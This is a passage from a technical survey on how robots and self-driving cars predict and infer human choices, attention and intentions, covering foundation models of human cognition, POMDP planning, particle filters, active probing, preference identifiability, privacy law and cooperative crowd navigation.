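Each of these repairs covers one kind of mistake, and a robot would have to identify which one applies. The alternative is to collect many choices and let a program find the patterns, as Peterson and colleagues (2021) did for gambles. Their dataset, choices13k, holds people's answers to 13,006 problems such as whether to take $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that a neural network detected regularities in these choices that all 21 existing theories had missed. The network reproduced the S-shaped value curve of prospect theory without being given it, and also showed that the value people put on an outcome depends on what else is on offer.

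A network trained on gambles can predict only gambles. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover psychology experiments in general. They wrote out 160 experiments as plain text, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people, and called the collection Psych-101. To make their model, Centaur, they trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the next choice in each transcript. The training added only 0.15% to the model's parameters and took about five days on one graphics processor.

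The table converts their scores into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person actually made.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialized psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines, where training had two or more than three | 66% | 54% | 38% |
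| Logical reasoning, a subject left out of training | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the specialized models, which included a version of prospect theory, in all but one of the familiar experiments, though the gain was moderate. The last row is somewhat suspect because its questions came from the American law school entrance test, which normally offers five answers. If these questions also had five, giving each answer an equal chance would have scored 20%.

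Centaur's critics argued that it might not be using the task descriptions. People tend to repeat their choices, so a program can often predict the next one from the earlier ones. According to Oh and Gobet, two groups of researchers reported that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they cut the text down to the person's past choices or removed the instructions, though each group tested it on only four experiments.

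Oh and Gobet repeated the test on 27 experiments with smaller models trained on the same data. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When the researchers replaced what people had seen and been told with vague placeholders ("a shape", "some points"), the models did worse than guessing, and they did worse still with past choices alone. These results answer the strong form of the criticism, at least for these models. But doing worse than guessing suggests that the odd text itself also hurt their predictions, so the test probably exaggerates how much they rely on content. The small effect of removing the instructions is still a concern, because a person who is told that the rules have changed will usually act on it at once.

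### Smaller models and harder tests

Model size mattered little for familiar tasks. Oh and Gobet trained 14 models ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters. With suitable settings, a model with 600 million parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. A model that small could plausibly run on a robot's own computer.

Model size mattered a great deal on 18 unfamiliar experiments. Across eight models compared, the typical probability given to the choice a person actually made ranged from 58% to 60% on familiar tasks but from 36% to 45% on unfamiliar ones, where the largest model did best. More worryingly, an ordinary 14-billion-parameter language model with no training on human choices scored 42% on the unfamiliar tasks, and only three of the 14 trained models beat it. Training on laboratory choices mostly taught the models about those laboratory tasks, and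 a robot in a hospital corridor would face situations even less like those in Psych-101 than the unfamiliar experiments were.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur on new tasks. It predicted people better than the Llama model it was built from, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. Their new dataset, Psych-201, has about 208,000 participants and 25.9 million responses.

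That study's main finding is that a base model, which has only learned to continue text, predicted people better than the same model after companies had trained it as a chatbot to follow instructions, to reason or to handle images. The differences were small, averaging 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations, but they appeared in almost every comparison. They are also growing. In the Qwen family of models, the gap for instruction-following versions rose from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. Greater randomness in the base models doesn't fully explain their advantage, because the trained versions were also worse at naming the single most likely choice.

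Giving a model details about the person doesn't help much. Binz and colleagues added age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire answers where they had them, and predictions of individuals hardly changed.

A person's choices of one kind can help predict their choices of another. In *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, Aguiar (2026) used data on 1,000 American adults who had made choices about risk, delay, losses and sharing money. Aguiar hid each person's choices of one kind and had a general-purpose model for tables of data predict them from the rest. The model's error was 17% lower than that of always guessing the typical answer. The gain vanished when the visible choices were shuffled between people, so it must have come from each person's consistency across different kinds of decision. The model also needed 100 other people's answers to the hidden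 question, which a robot may not have.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models released up to July 2026 on tasks that included personality surveys and economic games. It measured how well each model predicted individuals and how well its predictions matched the spread of answers in a population. Claude Opus 5 came first on individuals and Gemini 3.1 Pro first on populations. Centaur came second on populations but 18th on individuals. The best model picked the right survey answer only 32% of the time when given a person's demographic details, and 49% when given all their other answers.

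The leading general-purpose models underestimated how much people differ. Their predictions varied only 53% to 70% as much as real answers did, compared with 93% for Centaur. This is the more dangerous error for a robot, because a forecast that is right on average but too narrow leaves out the unusual people the robot most needs to allow for. Huang and colleagues then trained two models on a wider mix of human data. Their match to populations improved by 46% to 63%, but their predictions of individuals improved by only 4% to 12%.

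### Do language models think people are rational?

In 2024, large language models assumed that people choose much more rationally than they do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, gave several models 9,831 of the gambles in choices13k and asked what a person would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, while real people's choices correlated only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions correlated 0.61 with people's choices, and the best model's correlated 0.64.

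When the models didn't reason step by step, their predictions didn't assume rationality but weren't accurate either. GPT-4 Turbo's predictions sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all. Oddly, when the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers came closer to what humans had chosen.

People also tend to make the mistake of assuming that others choose rationally. Liu, Geng and colleagues also showed the models someone's choice among sets of objects and asked what that person liked. GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human judges. A model can therefore seem, to the people checking it, to understand people very well and still predict their choices badly.

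The evidence on newer models is less direct, because most of it concerns the models' own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models maximize expected gains unless told otherwise. Bini and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models were more human-like in tasks about preferences but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a form of prospect theory to people and models. People were far less consistent when choosing between losses than between gains, while Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and GPT-4.1 were more consistent when choosing between losses. Using the same consistency parameter, β, for gains and losses would therefore misdescribe both people and models.

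Models may also arrive at humanlike choices in a different way than people do. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium products. Describing the purchase as a treat made every model pick the premium product more often, as it does with people. According to the theory the researchers were testing, people do this because they start to care more about quality and less about price. The models showed both changes in only 26% of the cases measured. A model that doesn't show both could match people's average purchases and still mispredict how they would respond to a price increase.

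None of these studies tested how well a current frontier model forecasts people's gambles, so the size of the rationality bias in late 2026 is uncertain. Binz and colleagues found that the extra training hurt predictions most in reasoning and language tasks. They suspect that training models to give correct answers overwrites what they had learned about human errors. Until someone repeats the test on current models, a designer who uses a chatbot to guess what a driver will do at a yellow light should expect it to predict the sensible choice too often.

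## Estimating what a person notices, intends and prefers

A model of human choice can describe both cautious and reckless drivers, but a robot car still has to work out which kind is coming up behind it. It can't observe caution, attention or patience directly, so it has to estimate them from what people do, often within a few seconds, and choose its own actions while the estimate is still rough.

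### Planning with a hidden state

The standard formalism for this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, define one by seven parts:

- S, the possible states, including hidden features such as a driver's patience
- A, the robot's possible actions
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a turns state s into state s′
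- R(s, a, s′), the reward for that change
- O, the possible observations
- Z(o | s, a, s′), the probability of observing o after that change
- γ, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less

In an empty corridor the robot knows the state and needs neither O nor Z. In a POMDP it has only a belief b, which it updates after each action a and observation o:

b′(s′) ∝ Σ_s Z(o | s, a, s′) × T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

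The robot uses T to predict how the situation could have changed, and Z to give more weight to the changes that fit what it observed. It then looks for a policy (a rule that assigns an action to every belief) with the highest expected total reward.

A robot that plans from a belief may choose an action it would reject if it knew the state. Suppose a car wants to merge in front of a driver who is attentive with probability 0.7. An attentive driver makes room, which earns the car 10 points, but merging in front of an inattentive one loses 50. Waiting for a bigger gap earns 2 points either way. Merging earns 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8 points on average, so a planner that allows for both types of driver will wait, while one that considers only the likelier type will merge.

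Suppose the car can also edge towards the lane line, which loses it 1 point but reveals the driver's type for certain. It can then merge if the driver is attentive and wait otherwise, earning −1 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.6 points on average. A car that already knew the driver's type would never edge over, because it would lose a point and learn nothing. A car that was 99% sure the driver was attentive would also do better to merge at once.

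Real problems have far too many states and beliefs to be solved exactly. Finding an exact solution to a POMDP with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Planners therefore approximate, often with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and runs most of its simulations on the actions that have turned out well so far.

### One cycle of a particle filter

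Updating the belief exactly also takes too long when each driver has several hidden traits. A particle filter approximates the belief with many guesses, called particles. Sunberg and colleagues gave each nearby car its own filter with 1,000 particles, each a guess at all of that driver's traits.

Suppose a filter has 900 particles for the driver behind: 300 timid, 300 normal and 300 aggressive. When the robot's car starts to move over, the filter predicts that 0.75 seconds later a timid driver would be going 29.0 m/s, a normal one 29.5 m/s and an aggressive one 30.0 m/s. The driver's actual speed is 29.1 m/s.

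The filter then weights each particle by how well it predicted the speed:

weight = exp(−(actual speed − predicted speed)² / (2σ²))

With σ = 0.5 m/s, the value Sunberg and colleagues used for random variation in speed, the weights are 0.98, 0.73 and 0.20. If a particle wrongly predicted whether the driver would change lanes, the filter also multiplies its weight by 0.2. The filter then draws 900 new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, which gives about 463 timid, 343 normal and 94 aggressive particles. If the next observation gives the three types the same weights again, the numbers become about 566, 311 and 23.

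After enough cycles of drawing, all the particles may be copies of a few early guesses. The filter therefore makes small random changes to a tenth of the new particles so that it can still find a better explanation later.

### How much inference is worth

Sunberg and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much a car could gain from knowing other drivers' traits. The car started in the rightmost lane of a four-lane freeway and had to reach the leftmost lane as quickly as possible, without making anyone brake harder than 4 m/s².

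The other drivers followed two standard traffic models. One sets a driver's acceleration from their desired speed and the gap to the car ahead. The other makes them change lanes if they would gain enough acceleration, after allowing for the effect on the drivers behind. Together the models have eight hidden parameters per driver, including these:

| Hidden trait | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
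| Desired speed | 27.8 m/s | 33.3 m/s | 38.9 m/s |
| Desired time gap | 2.0 s | 1.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Maximum acceleration | 0.8 m/s² | 1.4 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| Politeness (weight on other drivers' acceleration) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The researchers set an upper bound on performance with a planner that knew every driver's true parameters, and a lower bound with one that assumed every driver was normal. Both used the same kind of tree search, so the difference in their results measures the benefit of knowing the parameters. When the parameters varied independently and each planner caused an average of 0.5 hard brakes per trip, the all-knowing planner reached the left lane in half the time, 9.0 seconds sooner. When both took 10 seconds to reach it, the all-knowing planner caused half as many hard brakes, 0.40 fewer per trip.

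A planner that inferred the traits with a particle filter and planned using the full probability distribution over them closed about half of this gap. A planner that used the same filter but treated its single best guess as true did little better than the lower bound. When all eight traits were perfectly correlated, so that a fast driver was always impatient, both planners closed the gap completely. With a correlation of 0.75, inference still recovered most of the performance the car lost by not knowing the traits.

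The correlation matters because steady driving reveals little beyond a driver's desired speed. In the acceleration model, a driver on a clear road who has reached that speed stops accelerating, whatever their politeness or preferred gap. The filter soon estimates the desired speed, but it can predict the driver's response to a merging car only if desired speed is correlated with the other traits. The value of inference therefore depends on how strongly speed and impatience are correlated among real drivers, which a simulation can't establish.

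In their follow-up, Sunberg and Kochenderfer set a stricter task. The car had to make its three lane changes within 1,000 m, and a trip counted as unsafe if any vehicle braked hard or fell below 15 m/s. They compared five planners with an all-knowing one, using 5,000 simulated trips for each setting:

| What the planner assumes about other drivers | Result |
|---|---|
| Everyone is normal | Often succeeds but causes many unsafe situations |
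| Each driver's traits change at random at every step | Very safe but never succeeds on more than 80% of trips |
| The average of the current belief is the truth | Usually better than the first two, but still overconfident |
| The traits are uncertain now but will be known after one step | Better still |
| The traits are uncertain and only further observation will reveal them | As good as the previous planner or better |

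The last planner typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50% compared with the first two. As the merging example shows, the fourth planner's flaw is that it never acts to find out the driver's type, because it assumes the next step will reveal it anyway.

In further tests, the planner performed substantially worse when real drivers varied more widely than it assumed, but only slightly worse when it assumed too much variety. A designer who is unsure how much drivers vary should therefore start with a broad range of guesses.

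These gains are probably close to the best that inference could achieve, because the simulated drivers obeyed the same equations that the filter used to interpret them, and their traits never changed during a trip. In both studies, the researchers also removed every action that could cause a collision, so none could occur. Sunberg and Kochenderfer name the driver models as the main weakness of their work, because traffic engineers designed those models to reproduce overall traffic flow.

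*Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (Li, Isele and colleagues, 2023) used trial and error to train a simulated car to turn left at a busy intersection. Adding a network that estimated whether each driver was aggressive and whether they meant to yield raised the rate of completed turns by 76.9%.

The car's learned policy depended heavily on those estimates. When the researchers relabeled some conservative drivers as aggressive, the car had fewer collisions but ran out of time more often. The opposite change caused more collisions. Even with the labels unchanged, wrong estimates of drivers' internal states and wrong forecasts of their paths caused most of the collisions. The network had learned from the simulator's record of whether each driver was conservative or aggressive, which no camera on a real road could provide.

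### Moving in order to learn

A self-driving car that stays in its lane may never find out whether the driver beside it would make room, because that driver has no reason to change speed. *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) proposes that the car find out by edging into the driver's lane and watching the response. An attentive driver will probably slow down, while a distracted one will carry on.

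To plan such a probe, the robot needs a measure of how much it expects to learn. The usual measure is the expected fall in the entropy of its belief:

H(b) = −Σ b(s) × log₂ b(s)

Entropy is zero when the robot is certain and 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely. The robot then chooses the actions that maximize

expected reward + w × [H(b) − expected H(b′)]

where b′ is the belief after it has seen the response, and the weight w sets how many points of reward a bit of information is worth.

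Suppose the car assigns equal probability to the driver being attentive or distracted. If it edges over, an attentive driver slows down with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. The probability that the driver is attentive then rises from 0.50 to 0.82 if they slow down, and falls to 0.11 if they don't. Edging over therefore reduces the expected entropy from 1 bit to 0.60 bits, an expected information gain of 0.40 bits. If the car stays in its lane, both types of driver carry on and it gains no information.

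Sadigh and colleagues found, both in simulation and with human drivers, that active probing estimated people's internal states significantly better than passive observation. But a better estimate is useful only if it improves the car's decisions. A planner that solved the POMDP exactly would need no bonus for information, because it would already account for the better decisions that information makes possible, as in the merging example. The bonus is a shortcut for planners that can't look far enough ahead, and if w is too high, the car will probe drivers even when their reactions wouldn't change what it does.

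A robot that acts to learn people's intentions may also test them at dangerous moments. In *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018) had ten people drive in a simulator, sometimes aggressively and sometimes conservatively, and used the recordings to build simulated drivers. Their robot car earned a bonus for actions it predicted would change its belief about a driver's intentions. They tested it in three situations with plenty of room and three in which the cars were already close, with 200 runs of each.

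Where there was room, probing got the car to its goal significantly sooner than not probing, and under 2% of runs included a near-miss, in which the cars were less than a second from colliding at their current speeds. Where the cars were close, probing still saved time but caused many near-misses. At the intersection, the near-miss rate was higher than the 35% that an older study had found in films of an urban junction.

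Chen and colleagues reduced the danger by multiplying the bonus by an estimate of how safe each action was. They based the estimate on recordings of an experimenter driving the robot car carefully. The car then probed in situations where the experimenter had probed and mostly waited in others, which made near-misses significantly rarer. Since the experimenter chose when probing was acceptable, the method is limited by their judgement and the range of situations they drove through.

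Sadigh and colleagues' method dealt with one person at a time and was slow, taking about 0.3 seconds to plan five steps. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to crowds. The robot estimates three personality traits for each person from how they walk, and a neural network predicts how people with different traits would respond to each path it might take. The robot scores each path by the total information it expects to gain about everyone nearby, with penalties for getting too close to people and for straying from its route. Planning ten steps takes 0.075 seconds with one person and 0.46 seconds with 30.

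In simulation, the probing robot's personality estimates had 29.2% less error on average than those of a robot that only watched, and its remaining uncertainty was 79.9% lower. The benefit was greatest in sparse crowds. With one person on a ring-shaped path, probing halved the error, but with 100 people the reduction was only 13%, because the people were already constantly reacting to one another.

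The tests with people were less impressive. Twenty participants each steered a figure through a simulated crowd, and the robot sorted them into two personality types. Its classification matched a standard questionnaire for 14 of them (70%), while always guessing the more common type would have matched for 11 (55%). One participant in five also reported unacceptable behaviour by a figure in the game, possibly the robot.

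In a second study, the same people judged the personalities of simulated walkers in short videos. They were right 81.5% of the time when the robot in the video was probing and 63.9% when it was passive. The probes drew out informative behaviour, at least from simulated walkers whose personality determined how they moved.

Like Sadigh and colleagues, Ji and colleagues assume that people don't try to influence the robot in return. On a real road, a driver who recognized the probe could pretend not to notice it so that the car would stay in its lane.

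### Has the pedestrian noticed?

For a pedestrian about to cross, the most useful thing to estimate may be whether they are taking the robot into account at all. Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick, in *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling*, reduce this to one number, the danger awareness coefficient α. A pedestrian picks the action with the lowest value of

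cost of not reaching the goal + α × cost of being near the car

If α is 1, the pedestrian avoids the car, and if it is 0, they walk as though the car weren't there. The researchers call the first pedestrian concerned and the second unconcerned. To allow for erratic behaviour, they also assume that half of all actions are chosen at random from five options: stopping, and walking or running in either direction.

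Suppose the car is close enough that a concerned pedestrian would stop. Random choice gives each of the five actions a probability of 0.1, and the action the pedestrian would choose deliberately gets another 0.5. A concerned person therefore keeps walking with probability 0.1, and an unconcerned one with probability 0.6. If the car starts with a probability of 0.50 that the person is concerned, one more step forward lowers it to 0.14 and a second lowers it to 0.03. If the car is still far away, both kinds of people would choose to keep walking, so their steps don't change the probability.

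The car can also give a warning, which may get an inattentive person's attention and shows how they respond. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues simulated 1,000 pedestrians, of whom half were concerned, a quarter unconcerned throughout and a quarter unaware until warned. Warnings reduced the number of slowdowns by about 90% and full stops by about 70%. These figures depend on the share of pedestrians who respond to a warning, which the researchers assumed to be a quarter and did not measure.

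Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, tested the idea on a small wheeled robot that met a person walking towards it. The robot correctly distinguished a concerned person from an unconcerned one. It deviated 62% more from its shortest path for the unconcerned person, because it had to do all the avoiding itself. Treating an unconcerned person as concerned would shorten this detour, so a designer who cares about speed would be tempted to make that mistake.

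If the car wrongly treats a pedestrian as unaware of it, it stops unnecessarily, but if it wrongly treats them as aware, it may hit them. Under the model above, a single pause raises the estimated probability that a pedestrian is concerned from 0.50 to 0.86, even if they paused to read a message and are about to walk on. A careful designer would therefore require more evidence that someone has noticed the car than that they haven't.

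### Several explanations for the same behaviour

The pause is an example of the identifiability problem, in which the same behaviour fits several mixtures of goals, beliefs and competence. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues' coefficient isn't designed to separate these mixtures. A value of 0 covers people who haven't seen the car, people who have seen it but expect it to give way, and children who don't recognize the danger. A concerned pedestrian who misjudges the car's position may also react so late that the car classifies them as unconcerned.

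More data can sometimes separate the explanations. In the acceleration model that Sunberg and colleagues used, a driver who is following another car at a steady speed wants a gap of

gap = standstill distance + time gap × speed

Suppose a driver wants a gap of 29 m at 25 m/s. They might want a gap of 4 m when stopped plus the distance travelled in 1 second, or only the distance travelled in 1.16 seconds. Watching them at that speed alone can't show which rule they follow. If the traffic slows to 5 m/s, they will want a gap of 9 m under the first rule but only 5.8 m under the second.

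For preferences, the difficulty goes deeper. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), proved that it remains even if the observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and at least three pairs always fit it:

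- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward for doing exactly what the person does
- a planner that always chooses the worst action, with the opposite reward
- a planner that ignores rewards and simply produces the behaviour, with a reward of zero for everything

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't rule out the three absurd pairs, because they are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. A realistic account, in which someone wants to get home safely but misjudges the timing of yellow lights, is likely to be more complicated.

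The theorem poses little problem for prediction, because all three pairs predict exactly the same actions. A robot that only has to keep out of someone's way can use any of them, but the choice matters for a robot meant to help. If a driver keeps running yellow lights, an assistant that treats this as a preference will help them do it more often, while one that treats it as a mistake will warn them.

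A robot in traffic has a more ordinary version of the problem. It sees a few seconds of behaviour, and explanations that agree so far may disagree in the next second. For a pedestrian who keeps walking in front of a car, a horn would separate some of them:

| Why the pedestrian keeps walking | What is unusual | Likely response to a horn |
|---|---|---|
| They haven't seen the car | Belief | Stops or jumps back |
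| They think the car is further away than it is | Competence | Looks again, then stops or hurries |
| They expect the car to give way | Belief about the car | Keeps walking |
| They don't mind the risk | Preference | Keeps walking |

The car still can't distinguish the last two explanations after the horn. It could test them by not slowing down, but that would be far too dangerous. The test is also unnecessary, because the car should brake in either case. A robot can often avoid the identifiability problem by choosing an action that is acceptable under every explanation it hasn't ruled out.

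When a person's behavior alone doesn't let a robot distinguish what they notice, intend and prefer, the robot needs other evidence or an assumption about people. A camera that tracks where a pedestrian is looking gives some evidence of what they have seen, even if the robot doesn't know what they want. A robot can also estimate a person's rationality coefficient β by watching them do an easy task with a known goal, then hold β fixed while it infers their goals in a harder task. The first method still assumes that people notice what they look at, and the second assumes that they are about as competent in one task as in the other.

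The noisy-rational model makes such an assumption by giving better actions higher probability. This rules out the planner that always chooses the worst action, and it is plausible for someone walking to a door. Sunberg and colleagues make another such assumption, that traits are correlated, which lets the robot infer an unseen trait from a visible one.

Some researchers instead collect labels for internal states. Chen and colleagues asked people to act aggressively, and Ji and colleagues asked people to fill in a questionnaire. But someone pretending to be an aggressive driver may not drive like a real one, and a questionnaire measures only how people describe themselves.

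A wrong assumption can produce a confident but mistaken estimate. When Ji and colleagues' simulated walkers followed a slightly different model of movement from the one the robot used, the robot could still distinguish the three personality types, but it rated the normal walkers as overly aggressive. This error might matter little if the robot used such estimates only to choose its path, but it could harm the person if the robot passed them on to an employer or an insurer.

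### Privacy and the law

A wider objection is that people on a street or in a corridor haven't agreed to let a machine assess their patience, attention or personality, and they can't easily refuse. Probing makes this worse, because the robot provokes a reaction to learn from it. Ji and colleagues' participants had agreed to take part in a study, but the researchers didn't tell them that a robot might be in the crowd.

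Drivers and pedestrians constantly make such guesses about one another, and a robot that made none would be more dangerous or get in people's way more. But a human driver soon forgets a hesitant pedestrian, while a fleet of cars could store millions of these estimates and link them to faces or number plates. The objection is therefore much stronger against keeping the estimates than against making them. A car can delete its estimates about a driver once they have parted with very little loss, since it will probably never meet that driver again.

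Ji and colleagues suggest keeping only the proportion of each personality type in the crowd. This protects individuals from later misuse of the records, although the robot still has to assess each person first. It also conflicts with their proposal to help diagnose autism from how people move. A diagnosis is useful only if it stays linked to the person, and it is far more sensitive than a guess about whether someone will let a car merge.

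Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not, for instance, protecting property against theft, and it doesn't permit general monitoring of employees' stress.

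The Act distinguishes emotions, such as anger or happiness, from physical states, such as pain or fatigue, so the ban does not cover a system that detects fatigue in a pilot or lorry driver to prevent accidents. The ban does not cover inferring intentions either. However, the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, and such systems are subject to other rules, including a requirement to tell people that they are in use. Whether a record of how someone walks counts as biometric data may depend on how the robot processes it.

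The ban applies in the hospital corridor because the nurse is at work there. A robot that predicts which door the nurse is heading for infers an intention, which the ban doesn't cover. It is less clear whether the ban covers attention, but a robot that checks whether the nurse has seen it, to avoid hitting them, probably qualifies for the safety exception. The exception would not cover estimating how irritated the nurse was and reporting this to a manager.

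## Planning for people who react to the robot

A robot can estimate a person's goal, attention and patience correctly and still plan badly if it assumes that its own movements won't change what the person does. In the corridor with people 5 m apart, the robot had a perfect forecast of the walkers but waited forever, because the forecast described what they would do if the robot stayed where it was.

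In the earlier merging example, merging ahead of another driver earned the car 10 points if they made room and lost it 50 if they didn't, while waiting earned 2. Drivers seldom slow down for no reason, so a forecast made before the car has chosen a plan might give only a 5% chance that this driver will leave a bigger gap. Merging then seems worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 50 = −47 points, and the car waits. But if drivers make room 90% of the time when a car signals and starts to move over, merging is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points. The car used the probability of the driver's action, P(u_H), when it needed the probability of that action given its own, P(u_H | u_R).

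The same mistake can be dangerous. A pedestrian who would have crossed the road before a car arrived may see it coming and stop halfway. *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (2026) lists deadlocks and collisions among the possible results of modelling this interaction badly.

### Forecasting everyone together

One way to link the forecast to the robot's own plan is to forecast the robot's path together with everyone else's, as if the robot were one more member of the crowd. Trautman and Krause proposed a method of this kind, called interacting Gaussian processes, in 2010. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, extended it and tested it among real people. The method has four steps:

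1. For each person, the program builds a probability distribution over whole paths with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating smooth curves from a few points. Each new sighting of the person narrows the distribution, and a likely destination counts as a sighting at the end of the path.
2. The program does the same for the robot, using the place it has to reach as the destination.
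3. It multiplies all these distributions together, as though everyone moved independently, and then multiplies the result by a term that makes near-collisions improbable.
4. It looks for the most probable combination of paths. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination, and the program starts again with new sightings.

The term in the third step is a product of one factor for every pair in the group at every moment:

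factor = 1 − α × exp(−distance / (2h²))

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect and h sets the safety margin. With α = 1 and 2h² = 0.25 m, the factor is 0 for two people in the same place, 0.33 at 10 cm, 0.86 at 50 cm and 0.98 at 1 m. A single near-collision therefore makes a whole combination of paths improbable.

Suppose a robot and a person meet head-on. On their own, the person would go straight on with probability 0.7 and the robot with probability 0.8; otherwise they would step aside. If the factor is 0.01 when both go straight and 1 in every other case, the probabilities become:

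| Robot | Person | If independent | With the interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | Straight on | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| Straight on | Aside | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Aside | Straight on | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Aside | Aside | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The robot goes straight on, and the forecast probability that the person will step aside has risen from 0.30 to 0.67. Some of this rise is reasonable, since people do make room, but the probability would be only 0.46 if the robot had no preference between the two options. The rest of the rise comes from the robot's preference for going straight, which the person can't see. The stronger that preference is, the more cooperation the method predicts.

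Trautman and Patel later raised a different objection, that a fixed margin h imposes an assumption about how far people will adapt. In their version, the expected amount of adaptation depends on how uncertain the forecast for each person is, so it is larger for someone whose path is hard to predict.

### The cafeteria trial

Trautman and colleagues tested the method at lunchtime in a university cafeteria. A wheeled robot had to travel 6 m between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, among 5 to 30 people. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, but the planners received data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot, roughly what onboard sensors would provide. Customers hardly noticed the first version of the robot, so the researchers built it up to the size of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

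They completed 488 runs in about three months, using five methods:

| Method | How it works | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative planner | Forecasts each person separately, with several possible goals | 126 | 63% |
| Interacting Gaussian processes | Forecasts everyone jointly, with one goal each | 89 | 28% |
| Multi-goal version | Forecasts everyone jointly, with several possible goals | 108 | 19% |
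| Reactive planner | Drives straight ahead at the highest speed that seems safe for the next half-second | 80 | None, by design |
| Human teleoperation | A person steers the robot by remote control | 85 | None, by design |

An operator stopped the robot if it came within 1 m of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other. These runs counted as unsafe, so the figures are rates of emergency stops, not collisions.

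The non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the multi-goal version. It found few safe paths through the crowd, so the robot tended to creep along the walls, where it couldn't steer precisely enough. The cooperative planners sent the robot into the crowd, and people made room. Modelling cooperation mattered more than modelling goals. The single-goal version had less information about where people were heading, yet was unsafe less than half as often as the non-cooperative planner.

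The reactive planner slowed sharply as the room filled. Above 0.55 people per square metre, it stopped and waited for the crowd to thin, an example of the freezing robot problem. The multi-goal planner was nearly as fast as the human operators at most densities, but the humans did better at all of them. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where people stand almost shoulder to shoulder, both the cooperative and non-cooperative planners failed consistently.

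The threefold difference exaggerates the benefit of cooperation, because the multi-goal planner mostly ran in thinner crowds. Only 21 of its 108 runs were at about 0.55 people per square metre or more, compared with 58 of the non-cooperative planner's 126. If it had faced the same mix of crowd densities as the non-cooperative planner, with its own rate of unsafe runs at each density unchanged, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe. By that estimate, modelling cooperation still halves the share of unsafe runs.

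An operator also had to stay within a few metres of the robot, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably influenced the crowd. People may have been making room for the operator. Because this affected every method, it matters less for comparing them than for the absolute rates, but it may have favoured the planners that relied on people to move.

One customer stood in front of the robot and, when it turned on the spot to find a way out, kept moving round to stay in front of it. The interaction term makes every close approach improbable, so it does not account for people who do this.

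Simulations can miss such problems. Trautman and Patel report that one version of the method had no collisions in a crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs on recordings of a real crowd. They attribute the difference to simulated pedestrians giving way too easily. Recorded pedestrians can't give way to a robot at all, so the rate when a robot moves among real people may lie between the two.

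### The person's best response

The joint forecast contains no reason why people make room. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, supply one by assuming that a driver has a reward function R_H and chooses the best response to the car's plan:

u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximizes R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

The car then chooses the plan that earns it the most, given that response:

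u_R* = the u_R that maximizes R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

The car has to solve the driver's optimization problem before it can score any of its own plans, so one optimization is nested inside the other. Dragan's handover robot used a similar structure, but here the driver has different aims from the car and plans more than one step ahead.

Trying every possible plan would take too long, so the car starts with one plan and improves it by small changes. To do this, it has to know how each change would alter the driver's response. At the driver's best response, the slope of R_H is zero, and it must still be zero after the car changes its plan. This condition gives

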